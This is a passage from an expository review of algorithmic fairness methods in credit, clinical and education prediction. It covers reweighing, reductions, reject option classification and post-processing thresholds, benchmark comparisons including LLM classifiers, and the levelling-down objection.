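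*Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (Ferrara, 2026) describes in-training methods as strictly tied to particular types of model. This fits the prejudice remover but not reductions, which leave the learning algorithm unchanged and only give it new labels and weights. A toolkit can also support fewer models than the method allows. Defrance and colleagues note that adversarial debiasing works in principle with any model trained by gradient descent, but that AIF360's version supports only a neural network with one hidden layer.

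Changing the definition of fairness is harder than changing the permitted gap. Massaging, reweighing and sampling aim only at statistical parity, so a bank that wants equal true positive rates instead has to choose another method. It can change the constraint in reductions or what the adversary receives in adversarial debiasing, but either way it has to retrain.

All the methods that change the data or the training still require protected attributes in the training data. A bank that never asks new applicants for their sex must still know the sex of the people in its training data. Agarwal and colleagues leave the case where the bank lacks this information as an open problem.

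## How the three approaches compare in experiments

When presenting themis-ml in 2017, Bantilan tested one method from each family: relabelling, the additive counterfactually fair model and reject option classification. The experiment was small, but the problems that arose in it still affect such comparisons.

### The themis-ml experiment

The German Credit data classify 1,000 loan applicants as good or bad risks. For all three protected attributes that Bantilan examined, the advantaged group had a larger share of good risks:

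| Protected attribute | Mean difference (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Sex | 7.48 | 1.35 to 13.61 |
| Foreign worker | 19.93 | 4.91 to 34.94 |
| Age below 25 | 14.94 | 7.76 to 22.13 |

The intervals are so wide that the data cannot show which of the three gaps is really the largest.

Bantilan compared five conditions:

1. Train on all features, including the protected attributes.
2. Leave out the protected attributes.
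3. Relabel the training data.
4. Use the additive counterfactually fair model.
5. Apply reject option classification to the predictions.

In each condition, Bantilan trained a logistic regression, a decision tree and a random forest, which combines many decision trees. Bantilan used tenfold cross-validation and averaged the mean difference and the *area under the curve* (AUC) over the ten test sets. AUC is the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen good risk a higher score than a randomly chosen bad one.

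With logistic regression, the ordinary model reproduced the gaps in the records, and all three fairness methods narrowed them. The gap for sex was the smallest to begin with and narrowed the least. Leaving out the protected attributes narrowed the age gap considerably with little loss of predictive power, but it did not narrow the gap for foreign workers.

With decision trees and random forests, the counterfactual method widened the gap for every protected attribute. Bantilan suggests that the method's assumptions may not suit nonlinear models, or that the step that computes the residuals should itself be nonlinear. A nonlinear step is unlikely to help, because with two groups the step can only estimate each group's average, and a nonlinear model would produce the same two averages.

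A likelier cause is that the residuals reveal each person's group. Suppose 30% of women and 50% of men own a telephone. The residual is then 0.7 or −0.3 for a woman and 0.5 or −0.5 for a man. A decision tree can separate women from men by splitting on this one number, but a logistic regression cannot easily do so. Many residual columns may reveal sex in this way, instead of the single column that stated it in the original data.

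Bantilan also looked at whether fairer predictions were less accurate. AUC tended to be slightly higher when the mean difference was larger, but the relationship was weak and noisy.

The German Credit data set is too small to support firm conclusions. It includes only 37 citizens, so each test set contained fewer than four on average, and a single changed decision moved the citizens' approval rate by about 27 points. In *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness*, Cruz and Hardt (2023) chose not to use German Credit because it is small, dates from 1973 to 1975, and has coding problems that make it impossible to recover the applicants' sex accurately. They also avoided COMPAS because other researchers had found serious errors in how its data were collected.

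### Two errors in comparisons

Hundreds of papers claim to improve on the post-processing method for equalized odds that Hardt and colleagues proposed in 2016. Cruz and Hardt argue that two errors have distorted these comparisons.

One error is to compare fairness methods that start from different models. Suppose a researcher compares *gradient boosting* trained with a fairness constraint to a logistic regression whose predictions were adjusted afterwards. Gradient boosting builds a series of small decision trees, each correcting the errors of those before it, and usually predicts better than logistic regression on tabular data. If the gradient boosting model is more accurate, the constraint may have nothing to do with it.

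The other error is to compare methods that leave different gaps. Researchers usually apply post-processing until the error rates are exactly equal, whereas most other methods leave some difference. The 300 fictitious applicants from the beginning show how much this matters. The table gives the best result that post-processing can achieve when neither error rate may differ between the groups by more than a given amount:

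| Largest permitted gap | Expected errors | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 78 | 73.9% |
| 0.05 | 74 | 75.4% |
| 0.10 | 70 | 76.8% |
| no limit | 60 | 80.0% |

At a gap of 0.10, post-processing is slightly more accurate than a rival method with an accuracy of 76% and the same gap. The rival would appear two points better if it were compared with exact post-processing.

This error was common partly because of the available software. Exact equality needs only a simple search for one pair of error rates that all groups can share. When a gap is permitted, each group can have its own pair, so the program has to search for all the pairs together. Cruz and Hardt showed that this joint search is a *linear program*, a standard type of problem that software solves quickly, and published a Python package for it, `error-parity`.

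### Unprocessing

To compare models on equal terms, Cruz and Hardt *unprocess* them after training by choosing the threshold for each group that gives the fewest errors, regardless of fairness. This shows how accurate a model's scores would be without a fairness constraint. An ordinary model hardly changes, because if its scores are calibrated within each group, the best threshold is the same for everyone. A model trained under a fairness constraint usually becomes more accurate, but the gap between groups returns.

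For each data set, the experiment had five steps:

1. Train 1,000 models, using 20 combinations of learning algorithm and fairness method with 50 random settings each.
2. Unprocess all of them.
3. Pick the single most accurate one on validation data.
4. Post-process it for every permitted gap, in steps of 0.01.
5. Compare the results with all 1,000 original models on test data.

Five of the six data sets come from the 2018 American Community Survey and have between 0.6 and 2.3 million rows each. The tasks were to predict income, commuting time, public health insurance, changes of address and employment. The sixth is a medical expenditure survey of 49,075 people. Cruz and Hardt ran each of the five census tasks twice, once with four racial groups and once with two. Including the medical survey, there were 11 tests and 11,000 models.

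In every test, post-processing the most accurate model matched or beat every other method at every level of disparity, within the 95% confidence intervals. Cruz and Hardt therefore recommend training the most accurate model possible and then choosing group-specific thresholds.

Fairness methods can still be useful during training. The most accurate model in each of the five main tests used gradient boosting, but in three of them it was also trained with a fairness method. Two of these three models used a pre-processing method that removes correlations with the protected attribute, and the other used the grid search version of reductions. Cruz and Hardt suggest that some fairness methods predict better because they use far more computing time.

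Some of the 11 tests are also less informative than others. With two groups instead of four, the most accurate models for changes of address and employment had a gap below 0.01 before any correction, so fairness methods had almost no gap to reduce. On the medical survey, the confidence intervals were wide.

Cruz and Hardt tested two pre-processing methods, two versions of the reductions approach and a version of gradient boosting with fairness constraints. They did not test reweighing, massaging, adversarial debiasing or reject option classification, and they measured only equalized odds. Their result supports group-specific thresholds in general, but not the thresholds that reject option classification chooses. The result also doesn't help a bank that cannot consider an applicant's group in its decisions.

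### When post-processing falls short

The experiments are consistent with Hardt and colleagues' proof that post-processing is the best way to achieve equalized odds when the scores are the best possible. But Woodworth and colleagues showed in 2017 that it can do worse than training with a fairness constraint when the original model is poorly suited to post-processing.

In a simple example, two groups of equal size live in separate neighbourhoods. In one, 90% of people repay their loans, and in the other, 10% do. An income check correctly identifies 85% of repayers and 85% of defaulters in each group. A bank wants a model that uses only one feature.

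| Rule | Accuracy | Satisfies equalized odds |
|---|---|---|
| Neighbourhood | 90% | no |
| Neighbourhood, then post-processing | 50% | yes |
| Income check | 85% | yes |

Training for accuracy alone selects the neighbourhood as the predictor. Post-processing cannot repair this model because everyone in a neighbourhood has the same score, so the only way to equalize the error rates is to approve the same share of both groups at random. Training with a fairness constraint would select the income check instead.

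The problem disappears if the model uses both features, because its scores then contain the information from the income check, and post-processing does at least as well as that check alone. So a bank with plenty of data and a flexible model can usually correct its predictions after training. A bank that has to use a short scorecard, or that buys a model with crude scores, may do better with a method that acts during training.

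Cruz and Hardt found no real case of this kind among their 11,000 models. They suggest gradient boosting comes close to the best possible scores on large tables but may be further from them on smaller data sets such as the medical survey. They did not test images or text.

Other researchers disagree about how to generalise from this. Xian and Zhao take the experiments as a sign that standard learning algorithms produce good enough scores for post-processing. In 2026, Ferrara still considered in-training methods typically the best at combining accuracy with fairness, because they optimise both at once. But optimising both at once is an advantage only if thresholds chosen after training cannot achieve the same result, which Cruz and Hardt tested.

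*Meta Optimality for Demographic Parity Constrained Regression via Post-Processing* (2025) gives theoretical support for post-processing models that predict a number, such as an interest rate, instead of a label. It proves that adjusting the predictions of a good ordinary model can be minimax optimal under statistical parity, meaning that no other method has a smaller worst-case error with the same amount of data. Developers can then concentrate on improving the ordinary model.

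### Reject option classification in a 2026 benchmark

Researchers still use reject option classification as a baseline. *BiasGuard* (2025), for example, compares a new method with it and the threshold optimizer on five data sets. In a larger comparison, *LLMs Are Not a Silver Bullet* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests eight conventional methods and eight ways of using large language models for the same predictions.

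The experiments used Adult, COMPAS and a data set of 30,000 credit card customers, with two protected attributes in each. Four types of model were trained with each conventional method on three random splits of the data, and the results were averaged. The table shows some of the results for sex. The first gap is in favourable-label rates and the second in true positive rates, both in percentage points.

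| Method | Adult: accuracy; gaps | COMPAS: accuracy; gaps | Credit cards: accuracy; gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 84.9%; 18.1, 9.6 | 64.6%; 28.4, 22.1 | 81.3%; 2.1, 1.1 |
| Reject option classification | 77.6%; 3.6, 15.7 | 64.7%; 5.7, 4.2 | 78.7%; 2.7, 1.8 |
| Post-processing for equalized odds | 82.6%; 10.5, 3.7 | 60.9%; 4.0, 2.5 | 80.9%; 1.0, 0.7 |
| Adversarial debiasing | 84.1%; 4.8, 21.8 | 65.0%; 34.8, 26.9 | 81.9%; 0.8, 0.7 |
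| Correlation tuning (pre-processing) | 84.5%; 13.3, 2.8 | 65.1%; 6.0, 4.6 | 81.2%; 0.9, 0.4 |

Reject option classification's results varied by dataset. It worked best on COMPAS, where it reduced the gaps in favourable-label rates and true positive rates by about four fifths without lowering accuracy. On Adult, it left the smallest gap in favourable-label rates of all eight methods, but it lowered accuracy by 7 percentage points and widened the gap in true positive rates. On the credit card data, it made accuracy and both gaps slightly worse.

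The software probably explains much of this. Li and colleagues used AIF360, whose search accepts any gap of up to 5 points by default and then maximises balanced accuracy. The gap in the credit card data was already only 2.1 points, so the search did not have to narrow it. The method raised balanced accuracy there from 62.8% to 68.9%, the best result of all eight methods. On Adult, too, it had the best balanced accuracy and the worst ordinary accuracy. Ranking by ordinary accuracy therefore puts the method at a disadvantage, because its search maximises balanced accuracy instead.

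Adversarial debiasing was just as inconsistent. On COMPAS, it widened both gaps for sex but cut the gap in favourable-label rates for race from 28.7 to 13.7 points. Testing it on only one of these attributes would therefore have misled a developer about the other.

Li and colleagues tested every method with the same four types of model, which avoids one of the errors that Cruz and Hardt describe. But the methods left gaps of very different sizes, so the table cannot show which would be most accurate at the same gap. The four types did not include gradient boosting, which performed best in Cruz and Hardt's tests.

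### Conventional methods and large language models

The main comparison used GPT-4o-mini as the language model. Li and colleagues turned each person's record into a sentence and asked the model for a prediction, usually after showing it 16 labeled examples. The eight strategies differed mainly in how they chose or altered these examples, for example by taking equal numbers from each group.

On average, the conventional methods were 11.1% more accurate, and their gaps were 48.3% smaller in favourable-label rates and 59.6% smaller in true positive rates. They were significantly fairer in 13 of 18 comparisons. Li and colleagues then tried GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Qwen3-Max-Thinking on the Adult data, and the conventional methods were still significantly better in 46 of 56 comparisons. These models are older than today's leading ones, so the size of the difference may have changed.

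Earlier studies had reported better results for language models. Li and colleagues attribute this mainly to test data with equal numbers of people from each group and with each label. When they used a random sample of Adult instead, the average gap in favourable-label rates more than doubled.

The comparison was also unequal because the conventional models learned from thousands of records, while the language model was given 16. Li and colleagues therefore fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini and Qwen2.5-7B on the full training data, adjusting the models' parameters. The fine-tuned versions did much better, but they were not significantly better than the conventional methods in any of the 18 fairness comparisons. Each took 1.1 hours and cost about $8 to train.

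Fine-tuning also produced a promising starting point for post-processing. Without any correction, the fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini was 87.1% accurate on Adult, compared with an average of 84.9% for the conventional models. By Cruz and Hardt's argument, the next step would be to apply group-specific thresholds to its scores. Li and colleagues did not test this because they combined fine-tuning only with methods that change the data.

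### Benchmarks of methods that change the data

In *Revisiting Pre-processing Group Fairness*, Oldfield, Xu and Kandanaarachchi (2025) built a program for comparing pre-processing methods and tested four of them. Reweighing completely removed the gap in the Adult, COMPAS and German Credit records, as its formula guarantees. When they trained a logistic regression on the reweighted Adult data, the gaps in its predictions were smaller at most thresholds and balanced accuracy was about the same.

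*Learned fair representations* replaces each record with a version meant to hide the person's group. On German Credit, it gave all 1,000 applicants the favourable label. This reduces the gap between groups to zero, but a model trained on these labels cannot learn to distinguish good risks from bad ones. On COMPAS, only 161 of the original 2,795 favourable labels remained.

The *disparate impact remover* adjusts the features but not the labels. It therefore could not change the group measures that Oldfield and colleagues applied to the data, which depend only on labels and group. They saw no effect and concluded that the method is insufficient on its own, but evaluating it requires training a model on the adjusted features and measuring the model's predictions.

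Saini and colleagues found less benefit from reweighing. They trained random forests on 11 data sets with the standard weights, with equal weights and with weights from their genetic algorithm. For each set of weights, they measured how much of the range of possible trade-offs between accuracy and fairness the models covered, on a scale from 0 to 1. When fairness was measured by statistical parity, the standard weights scored 0.045 higher than equal weights, with a 95% interval from −0.04 to 0.14, so they may have helped somewhat or not at all.

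This measure favours methods that produce many different trade-offs. The genetic algorithm tried 1,000 sets of weights for each split of the data. The standard formula gives only one set, so the models that used it differed only because of randomness in the forests. When the goals were accuracy and statistical parity, the genetic algorithm was significantly better than both alternatives on 10 of the 11 data sets, but on only two when a measure based on false negatives replaced statistical parity.

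*Correlation tuning*, the pre-processing method in the table above, records some advantaged people with the favourable label as members of the disadvantaged group, without changing any labels or weights. In the earlier example with 40 women and 60 men, it would record 10 of the 30 men with the favourable label as women. Each group would then have 50 members, 20 of them with the favourable label.

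Xiao, Xue and colleagues (2025) introduced this method in *Fairness Is Not Just Ethical* and tested it on ten tasks with six types of model, repeating each experiment 20 times. A version that searches for the best number of changes reduced the gap in favourable-label rates by 46.9% and the gap in true positive rates by 51.0%. This was more than three percentage points better than the five other methods they tried. In one table, the results for COMPAS and for credit card defaults appear to be swapped for two of the six types of model. This would not affect averages over all ten tasks.

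Xiao and colleagues developed the method because earlier studies had found post-processing more effective than pre-processing. But that finding depends on how one classifies the methods. One of their examples of post-processing is FairMask, which replaces people's protected attributes with estimates before the model makes its predictions. Li and colleagues count it as pre-processing, and they put two of Xiao and colleagues' other examples, which train additional models and combine the predictions, in a separate category for ensembles. None of these methods resembles group-specific thresholds, so their success is weak evidence of how well reject option classification works.

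### A test on clinical data

*Toward Fairness in Machine Learning Models for Predicting Treatment Retention* (Wang, Vivas-Valencia and colleagues, 2026) compared one method from each family on 366,825 courses of treatment for opioid addiction in the United States. The models predicted which patients would leave treatment early, so that clinics could offer them more support. A false positive is a patient who was predicted to leave early but didn't.

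Without correction, false positives were much more common among Black patients than among white patients. The table gives the gap in false positive rates, in percentage points, averaged over ten runs:

| Model | No correction | Reweighing | Reductions | Threshold optimizer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 29.7 | 1.4 | 1.1 | 0.6 |
| Random forest | 25.3 | 4.5 | 4.9 | 3.1 |
| Gradient boosting | 26.8 | 3.2 | 4.5 | 1.4 |
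| Neural network | 28.3 | 4.3 | not tested | 19.9 |

The threshold optimizer left the smallest gap for three of the four models but largely failed with the neural network. Wang and colleagues suspect that the network's scores were too close to 0 or 1 for a change of threshold to make much difference. This explanation is not fully convincing, because a threshold can be set anywhere between two people's scores, however extreme. The thresholds may instead have suited the validation data but not the test data. In either case, a clinic would have to check the gap on new patients before relying on the method.

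Even within this study, the choice of measure can reverse the result. With gradient boosting, reweighing widened the gap in false positive rates between patients under and over 55 from 5.3 to 7.5 percentage points. But when Wang and colleagues compared three age groups, the ratio of the lowest rate to the highest improved from 0.76 to 0.89.

The methods also sometimes narrowed a gap by raising the error rate for both groups, so the table does not show which method is best for patients. It also does not test Cruz and Hardt's conclusion about accuracy, because the remaining gaps differ.

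### Results that recur across studies

Leaving out the protected attribute is an unreliable way to reduce gaps between groups, across data sets and models. In the themis-ml experiment, it did not reduce the gap for foreign workers. When Wang and colleagues retrained their models without the protected attributes, predictive performance hardly changed and the gaps between groups remained.

Learned fair representations did badly in both studies that included it. Cruz and Hardt found that it could achieve very small gaps, but only with a steep loss of accuracy. This fits Oldfield and colleagues' observation that the method had changed or removed most of the information in the labels.

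The reductions approach performed well in both studies that tested it. In Cruz and Hardt's experiments, the version that mixes several classifiers was one of the two best methods that act before or during training, and on the clinical data it removed most of the racial gap for all three models that could use it. But Cruz and Hardt found that the two versions took ten to a hundred times as long as training an ordinary gradient boosting model, while finding the thresholds for post-processing usually took only a few seconds once the scores were available.

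## Who gains and who loses when predictions are relabelled

Most of these experiments report the gap between groups and the accuracy that remains. Neither figure shows whether the disadvantaged group got more loans or the advantaged group got fewer.

### Three ways to close a gap

The bank from the beginning approves 100 of 200 advantaged applicants and 25 of 100 disadvantaged ones, a mean difference of 0.25. Each of these changes reduces it to zero:

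| Change | Approval rate in both groups | People who gain a loan | People who lose a loan | Expected extra errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raise the disadvantaged group | 50% | 25 | 0 | 15 |
| Lower the advantaged group | 25% | 0 | 50 | 30 |
| Do both | 40% | 15 | 20 | 21 |

To tell these apart, a developer has to report each group's approval rate before and after the change. Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, criticise the usual practice of reporting only the difference between groups, because it hides who lost and whether anyone gained.

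Getting a loan does not always benefit the borrower either. The 25 people in the first row all have a score of 0.2, so about 20 of them will default. Goethals, Delaney and colleagues point out in *Resource-constrained Fairness* (2024) that a failed loan can bankrupt the borrower as well as the lender.

### The levelling-down objection

*Levelling down* means making a better-off group worse off when the loss isn't needed for anyone else to gain. The objection to it comes from moral philosophy, particularly from Derek Parfit. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) summarises the objection as the view that less inequality is not desirable if it requires lowering the better-off to the level of the worse-off.

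Mittelstadt and colleagues apply this to an imaginary system that predicts lung cancer and misses more future cases among Black patients than among white patients. Its developers first change some uncertain predictions for Black patients from "low risk" to "high risk". This causes more unnecessary check-ups but finds more cancers. Eventually, further changes of this kind would reduce accuracy too much, but a gap remains. The developers can still close it by changing some white patients' predictions from "high risk" to "low risk". Doctors would then miss more cancers among white patients, and no Black patient would be better off.

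Few developers would choose this deliberately. It happens because a criterion such as equal opportunity requires equal rates but sets no minimum for them. Developers then look for the most accurate model that meets the criterion, and changing the uncertain predictions in both groups reduces accuracy the least.

Reject option classification does this by design. Among the twelve applicants in the earlier example, setting θ to 0.565 gave loans to two more women and took one from a man with a score of 0.53. The bank could instead have left the men's decisions unchanged and also approved the woman with a score of 0.41, so that five of six applicants in each group got loans. That would have raised the expected number of extra errors from 0.22 to 0.34.

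Mittelstadt and colleagues ran the introductory example from Fairlearn's guide, which applies the reductions method to the Adult data. For all three fairness criteria they tried, the method raised one group's rate and lowered the other's. They acknowledge that this does not prove the losses were unnecessary.

In a larger test, *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?* (Tomar, 2025) applied equalized-odds thresholds to four prediction tasks based on US census data. Accuracy fell by 13.3 percentage points both in the whole population and in the worst-off combination of race and sex. But a careful developer would have rejected most of these models, because accuracy stayed within one point of the original in only 1.7% of the cases where the thresholds narrowed a gap for race or sex.

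Levelling down could satisfy a legal settlement. In 2022, Meta agreed with the US Department of Justice to make the audience of each housing advertisement more like the people eligible to see it. *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (Imana, Shen and colleagues, 2025) points out that the agreed measure compares only each group's share. Suppose the eligible audience is half men and half women, and Meta shows an advertisement 4,000 times to men and 6,000 times to women. Showing it to women 2,000 fewer times would remove the disparity without benefiting any man.

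Imana and colleagues then ran pairs of identical advertisements with and without Meta's correction. The correction reduced the disparity but raised the cost per person reached, so the same budget reached fewer people. When they split the budget between groups instead, the advertisements reached more people in every group than under Meta's system.

Levelling down can also insult the people who asked for equality, as when Jackson, Mississippi, closed all its public swimming pools after a court ordered it to desegregate them. But Mittelstadt and colleagues accept that levelling down is sometimes justified. A county in Oregon, for example, suspended all marriage licences during a dispute over same-sex marriage, as a temporary step towards extending marriage to everyone. The researchers doubt that developers of fair classifiers usually have a similar purpose.

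### When the number of places is fixed

A university with a fixed number of places cannot admit more women without admitting fewer men. Goethals and colleagues accept this transfer of places and argue that the university would be levelling down if it left places empty.

Suppose the bank has money for exactly 125 loans. To equalise approval rates, it must approve about 42% of each group, which moves about 17 loans from the advantaged group to the disadvantaged one. Goethals and colleagues proved that when the number of approvals is fixed, minimising the harm to the worst-off group leads to equal harm, because as long as one group is worse off, moving an approval to it from another group reduces the greatest harm. The proof covers harms that shrink as a group gets more approvals, such as a low approval rate.

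Reject option classification does not keep the number of favourable decisions fixed. In the earlier example with 200 women and 800 men, θ = 0.6 gave loans to 25 women and took them from 100 men, so the bank made 75 fewer loans. If the bank could afford the original number, the symmetric critical region levelled down by withholding loans it could have made. The most accurate rule for statistical parity avoided this by moving exactly 40 loans from men to women.

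### Requiring that no group lose

Mittelstadt and colleagues propose *minimum rate constraints*, which require a chosen rate, such as the approval rate, to reach a set minimum in every group. Lowering one group's rate does not help meet the minimum. On the Adult data, they raised women's rate of favourable predictions to the men's level without changing the men's rate. This reduced accuracy more than ordinary statistical parity did. Raising women's rate only to the level it would reach under ordinary parity lost less accuracy, but left a gap between women and men. These results come from training data, so they may differ for new people.

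*What's Distributive Justice Got to Do with It?* (2024) points out that a minimum does not completely rule out levelling down. If the minimum approval rate is 40% and two groups have rates of 60% and 50%, a bank can lower both to 40% and still comply. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* prevents this by giving each group its own baseline.

Two papers use the ordinary classifier as the baseline. *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs* (2026) defines "no harm" as a risk no higher than under that classifier for any group. *Maximin Relative Improvement* (2026) describes a training method that guarantees this by maximising the smallest relative improvement of any group. The guarantee requires that the ordinary classifier be one of the models the method can choose. Choosing it would give every group an improvement of zero, so the model with the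 largest minimum improvement cannot leave any group worse off.

Risk here means prediction error, so a group could keep its accuracy and still get fewer loans. A bank could instead prevent any group's approval rate from falling. But if it already lends all the money it has, no group can then gain, and the existing gap becomes permanent. Whether to protect the advantaged group's current share depends on whether that share was fair.

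### Is bias mitigation a zero-sum game?

In *Software Fairness Dilemma* (2025), Chen, Li and colleagues measured gains and losses separately for each group. They tested eight methods, including reweighing, adversarial debiasing and post-processing for equalized odds, but not reject option classification. Five data sets and four types of model gave 44 tasks, 32 with one protected attribute and 12 with two. They repeated each experiment 20 times.

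The table counts statistically significant changes in the 256 combinations of a method and a single-attribute task:

| Rate | Advantaged group: fell / rose | Disadvantaged group: fell / rose |
|---|---|---|
| Favourable-label rate | 133 / 19 | 8 / 164 |
| True positive rate | 130 / 19 | 11 / 142 |
| False positive rate | 117 / 17 | 7 / 156 |

With reweighing, for example, the advantaged group's average favourable-label rate fell from 48.9% to 44.6%, and the disadvantaged group's rose from 34.8% to 38.5%. Earlier studies of image and text models had found that fairness methods often lowered results for the advantaged group without helping the disadvantaged one. Chen and colleagues conclude that methods for tabular data have a different effect, which they describe as zero-sum.

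That description is too strong, because in a zero-sum game one side's gain equals the other's loss, and the table shows only that gains and losses tend to occur together. Chen and colleagues themselves show that the losses were partly avoidable. They applied MirrorFair, a method that combines the predictions of two models, only to the disadvantaged group. That group's favourable-label rate was practically the same as before in 31 of 32 tasks, while the advantaged group's was significantly higher in 19. Accuracy did not change significantly in 28. By Mittelstadt and colleagues' definition, such an avoidable loss is levelling down, even if the other group gains.

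The one-sided version left a significantly larger gap in favourable-label rates in 16 of the 32 tasks. It also raised the overall favourable-label rate by 3.3 percentage points, compared with 2.3 for the ordinary version. A bank using the one-sided version would have to fund 33 more loans per 1,000 applicants than before any correction.

Chen and colleagues also tried lowering the disadvantaged group's threshold until its favourable-label rate matched the other group's. This resembles reject option classification, except that nobody in the advantaged group loses a favourable label. It was less accurate than MirrorFair in 24 of 32 tasks, so sparing the advantaged group can reduce accuracy.

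### A college early warning system

A favourable label can harm the person who receives it. *Fairness Theatre*, by McConvey, Zhai and colleagues, examines a system at a public college in Ontario that predicts which new students will complete their programme on time. Advisers contact the students it flags as at risk. If the system wrongly predicts that a struggling student will succeed, that student is left off the advisers' list. A successful student who is flagged by mistake takes up an adviser's time and may feel that the college doubts their ability.

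The college obtained its system from a vendor and could not change how it worked. McConvey and colleagues could not test the system itself, so they used gradient boosting to build a replica from 168,550 student records. Like the college, they left the model unchanged, and they adjusted only its predictions. They tested six methods on 42,138 students whose records they had not used for training or for choosing settings.

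Besides reject option classification and two methods based on bias scores, the study tested three others. *GetFair* looks for a better threshold for everyone, and *decoupled classifiers* fit a separate correction for each group. *Group-balanced conformal prediction* sets each group's threshold so that about half of its members are predicted to succeed. The table shows the results for domestic and international students. "Missed" is the false positive rate, the share of struggling students whom the system predicts to succeed.

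| Method | Predictions changed | Domestic: predicted to succeed; missed | International: predicted to succeed; missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | – | 75.6%; 43.8% | 91.6%; 56.3% |
| GetFair | 942 | 79.4%; 49.9% | 91.6%; 56.4% |
| Decoupled classifiers | 0 | 75.6%; 43.8% | 91.6%; 56.3% |
| Reject option classification, favouring the smallest group | 1,141 | 71.3%; 38.4% | 92.1%; 58.2% |
| Bias scores (Chen, Klochkov and Liu) | 76 | 75.6%; 43.8% | 91.2%; 55.1% |
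| Bias scores (adapted from Lohia and colleagues) | 706 | 75.6%; 43.8% | 95.6%; 77.3% |
| Group-balanced conformal prediction | 15,485 | 47.0%; 16.4% | 43.6%; 8.7% |
| Reject option classification, favouring the group with the lowest rate | 1,579 | 79.4%; 49.9% | 88.1%; 46.2% |

The researchers ran reject option classification with θ = 0.6 and treated the smallest group, international students, as disadvantaged. The system already predicted success more often for these students, so the correction widened the gap from 16 to 21 percentage points.

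The next run instead favoured the group with the lowest rate of predicted success. The gap shrank to less than 9 points, but the system missed half of the struggling domestic students, up from 44%.

The published rates imply that the test data included about 8,300 struggling domestic students and 2,750 struggling international students. The second version removed about 500 of these domestic students from the advisers' list and added about 280 of the international students, so advisers would miss over 200 more struggling students. The first version favoured the wrong group, but advisers using it would find about 400 more struggling students, mainly because it flagged many more domestic students. A college that looked only at the gap would choose the second version, which identifies fewer struggling students.

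The method adapted from Lohia and colleagues also favoured the smallest group. All 706 predictions it changed were for international students, and about 580 of these students were struggling. When the researchers named domestic students as the disadvantaged group instead, the method changed no predictions, because the adaptation works only when the disadvantaged group is a minority.

Closing the gap between men and women did much more harm. The method of Chen, Klochkov and Liu brought the true positive rate above 99% for both sexes, which almost eliminated the difference. But the share of struggling students it missed rose from 56% to 84% among women and from 41% to 73% among men, leaving about 3,400 more students whom no adviser would contact. McConvey and colleagues call such results *fairness theatre*, because the measures on a dashboard converge while the errors that affect people persist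 or get worse.

Group-balanced conformal prediction, by contrast, found most struggling students but flagged about half of all students. At a college with 15 advisers and 3,000 new students, each adviser would have to contact about 100 students in the first weeks of term.

These figures come from one college and a replica whose predictions may differ from the real system's. McConvey and colleagues do not expect the exact error rates to apply elsewhere. The records also list students who transferred or left for financial reasons as unsuccessful and do not show who had received support, so the study cannot show how many students an adviser's call would have helped. The mistake about group size does not depend on these details and could happen wherever the smaller group has the higher rate.

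### Who counts as disadvantaged

The mistake came from this implementation, not from the 2012 rule. A college could detect it by comparing each group's rates before and after the correction, without access to the model.

Which group is disadvantaged depends on what happens to people after they get the label, which the scores do not measure. Domestic students had the lower rate of predicted success, so they were disadvantaged if that prediction is a benefit. If the benefit is help from an adviser, struggling international students were worse off, since the system missed 56% of them and only 44% of struggling domestic students.

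McConvey and colleagues also could not determine why international students had higher predicted success. The difference might reflect bias, selective admissions or better support. They suggest that students and staff should help define disadvantage, considering the conditions that affect academic results.

### Small groups and people in several groups

When the researchers corrected for gender, the smallest group had 42 students in the test data. The college had formed this group by combining non-binary students, those who declined to answer and those with missing data. Reject option classification changed 1,688 predictions, but only four in this group. The rest of the changes moved men and women onto the advisers' list. The rates imply that three of the four students newly predicted to succeed were struggling.

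The correction also widened the gap in predicted success between women and men, from 10.8 to 12.1 percentage points. The implementation treated both groups as advantaged because neither was the smallest group.

With so few students, it is hard to tell whether a method helps. Only 18 of the 42 students succeeded, so changing the prediction for one of them moves the true positive rate by almost 6 percentage points. Before correction, the 95% interval for this rate ran from 43% to 88%. Decoupled classifiers needed at least 20 students in a group to fit a correction, and predicted failure for everyone in smaller groups.

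For people who belong to several groups, the average effect of a method can be misleading. Chen and colleagues divided people by two protected attributes and ranked the four resulting subgroups by their share of favourable labels in the training data. Across 84 combinations of method and task, the favourable-label rate of the lowest-ranked subgroup rose significantly in 57 and fell in four. The top subgroup's rate fell in 41 and rose in 15. The second-ranked subgroup's rate rose in 23 and fell in 25, so whether its members gained depended on the method and the data.

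When a method narrowed the gap for race or sex by at least one point, Tomar found that the gap between combined subgroups widened or the accuracy of the worst-off subgroup fell in 69.9% of cases. But even rerunning the ordinary model with a different random seed produced the same pattern in 55.0% of cases. Equalized-odds thresholds produced it in 94.2%. Among the few threshold models that stayed within one point of the original accuracy, the rate was 61.7%, which Tomar could not distinguish from the effect of rerunning the model.

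A different subgroup was also often the worst off after the thresholds changed. A developer who records only the lowest accuracy could miss this, so the report should also name the subgroup. Tomar left out subgroups with fewer than 25 people in the test data because their rates would be too unreliable.

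## Using group membership at the moment of decision

Reject option classification and group-specific thresholds need every applicant's group before the decision, and they can give two applicants with the same score different decisions because one is a woman and the other a man. A bank that only measures how its decisions affect each group can do so afterward, and can keep applicants' group membership from its loan officers.

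### Two applicants with the same score

If a woman and a man applying for a loan both score 0.55, the ordinary threshold approves both, but reject option classification with θ = 0.6 approves only the woman. If both score 0.45, the ordinary threshold refuses both, while reject option classification still approves the woman. The man can object that nothing in his record explains the difference, since a woman with his score would have got the loan.

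One reply is that the classifier may underestimate women's chances, so the same score may mean different things for the two groups. Another is that biased labels may have lowered her score or raised his. Whether these replies succeed depends on what is wrong with the scores. The table shows the corrected scores and the resulting decisions at a threshold of 0.5.

| Error in the scores | Woman at 0.45 | Man at 0.45 | Woman at 0.55 | Man at 0.55 |
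|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.45, refuse | 0.45, refuse | 0.55, approve | 0.55, approve |
| 0.10 too low for women | 0.55, approve | 0.45, refuse | 0.65, approve | 0.55, approve |
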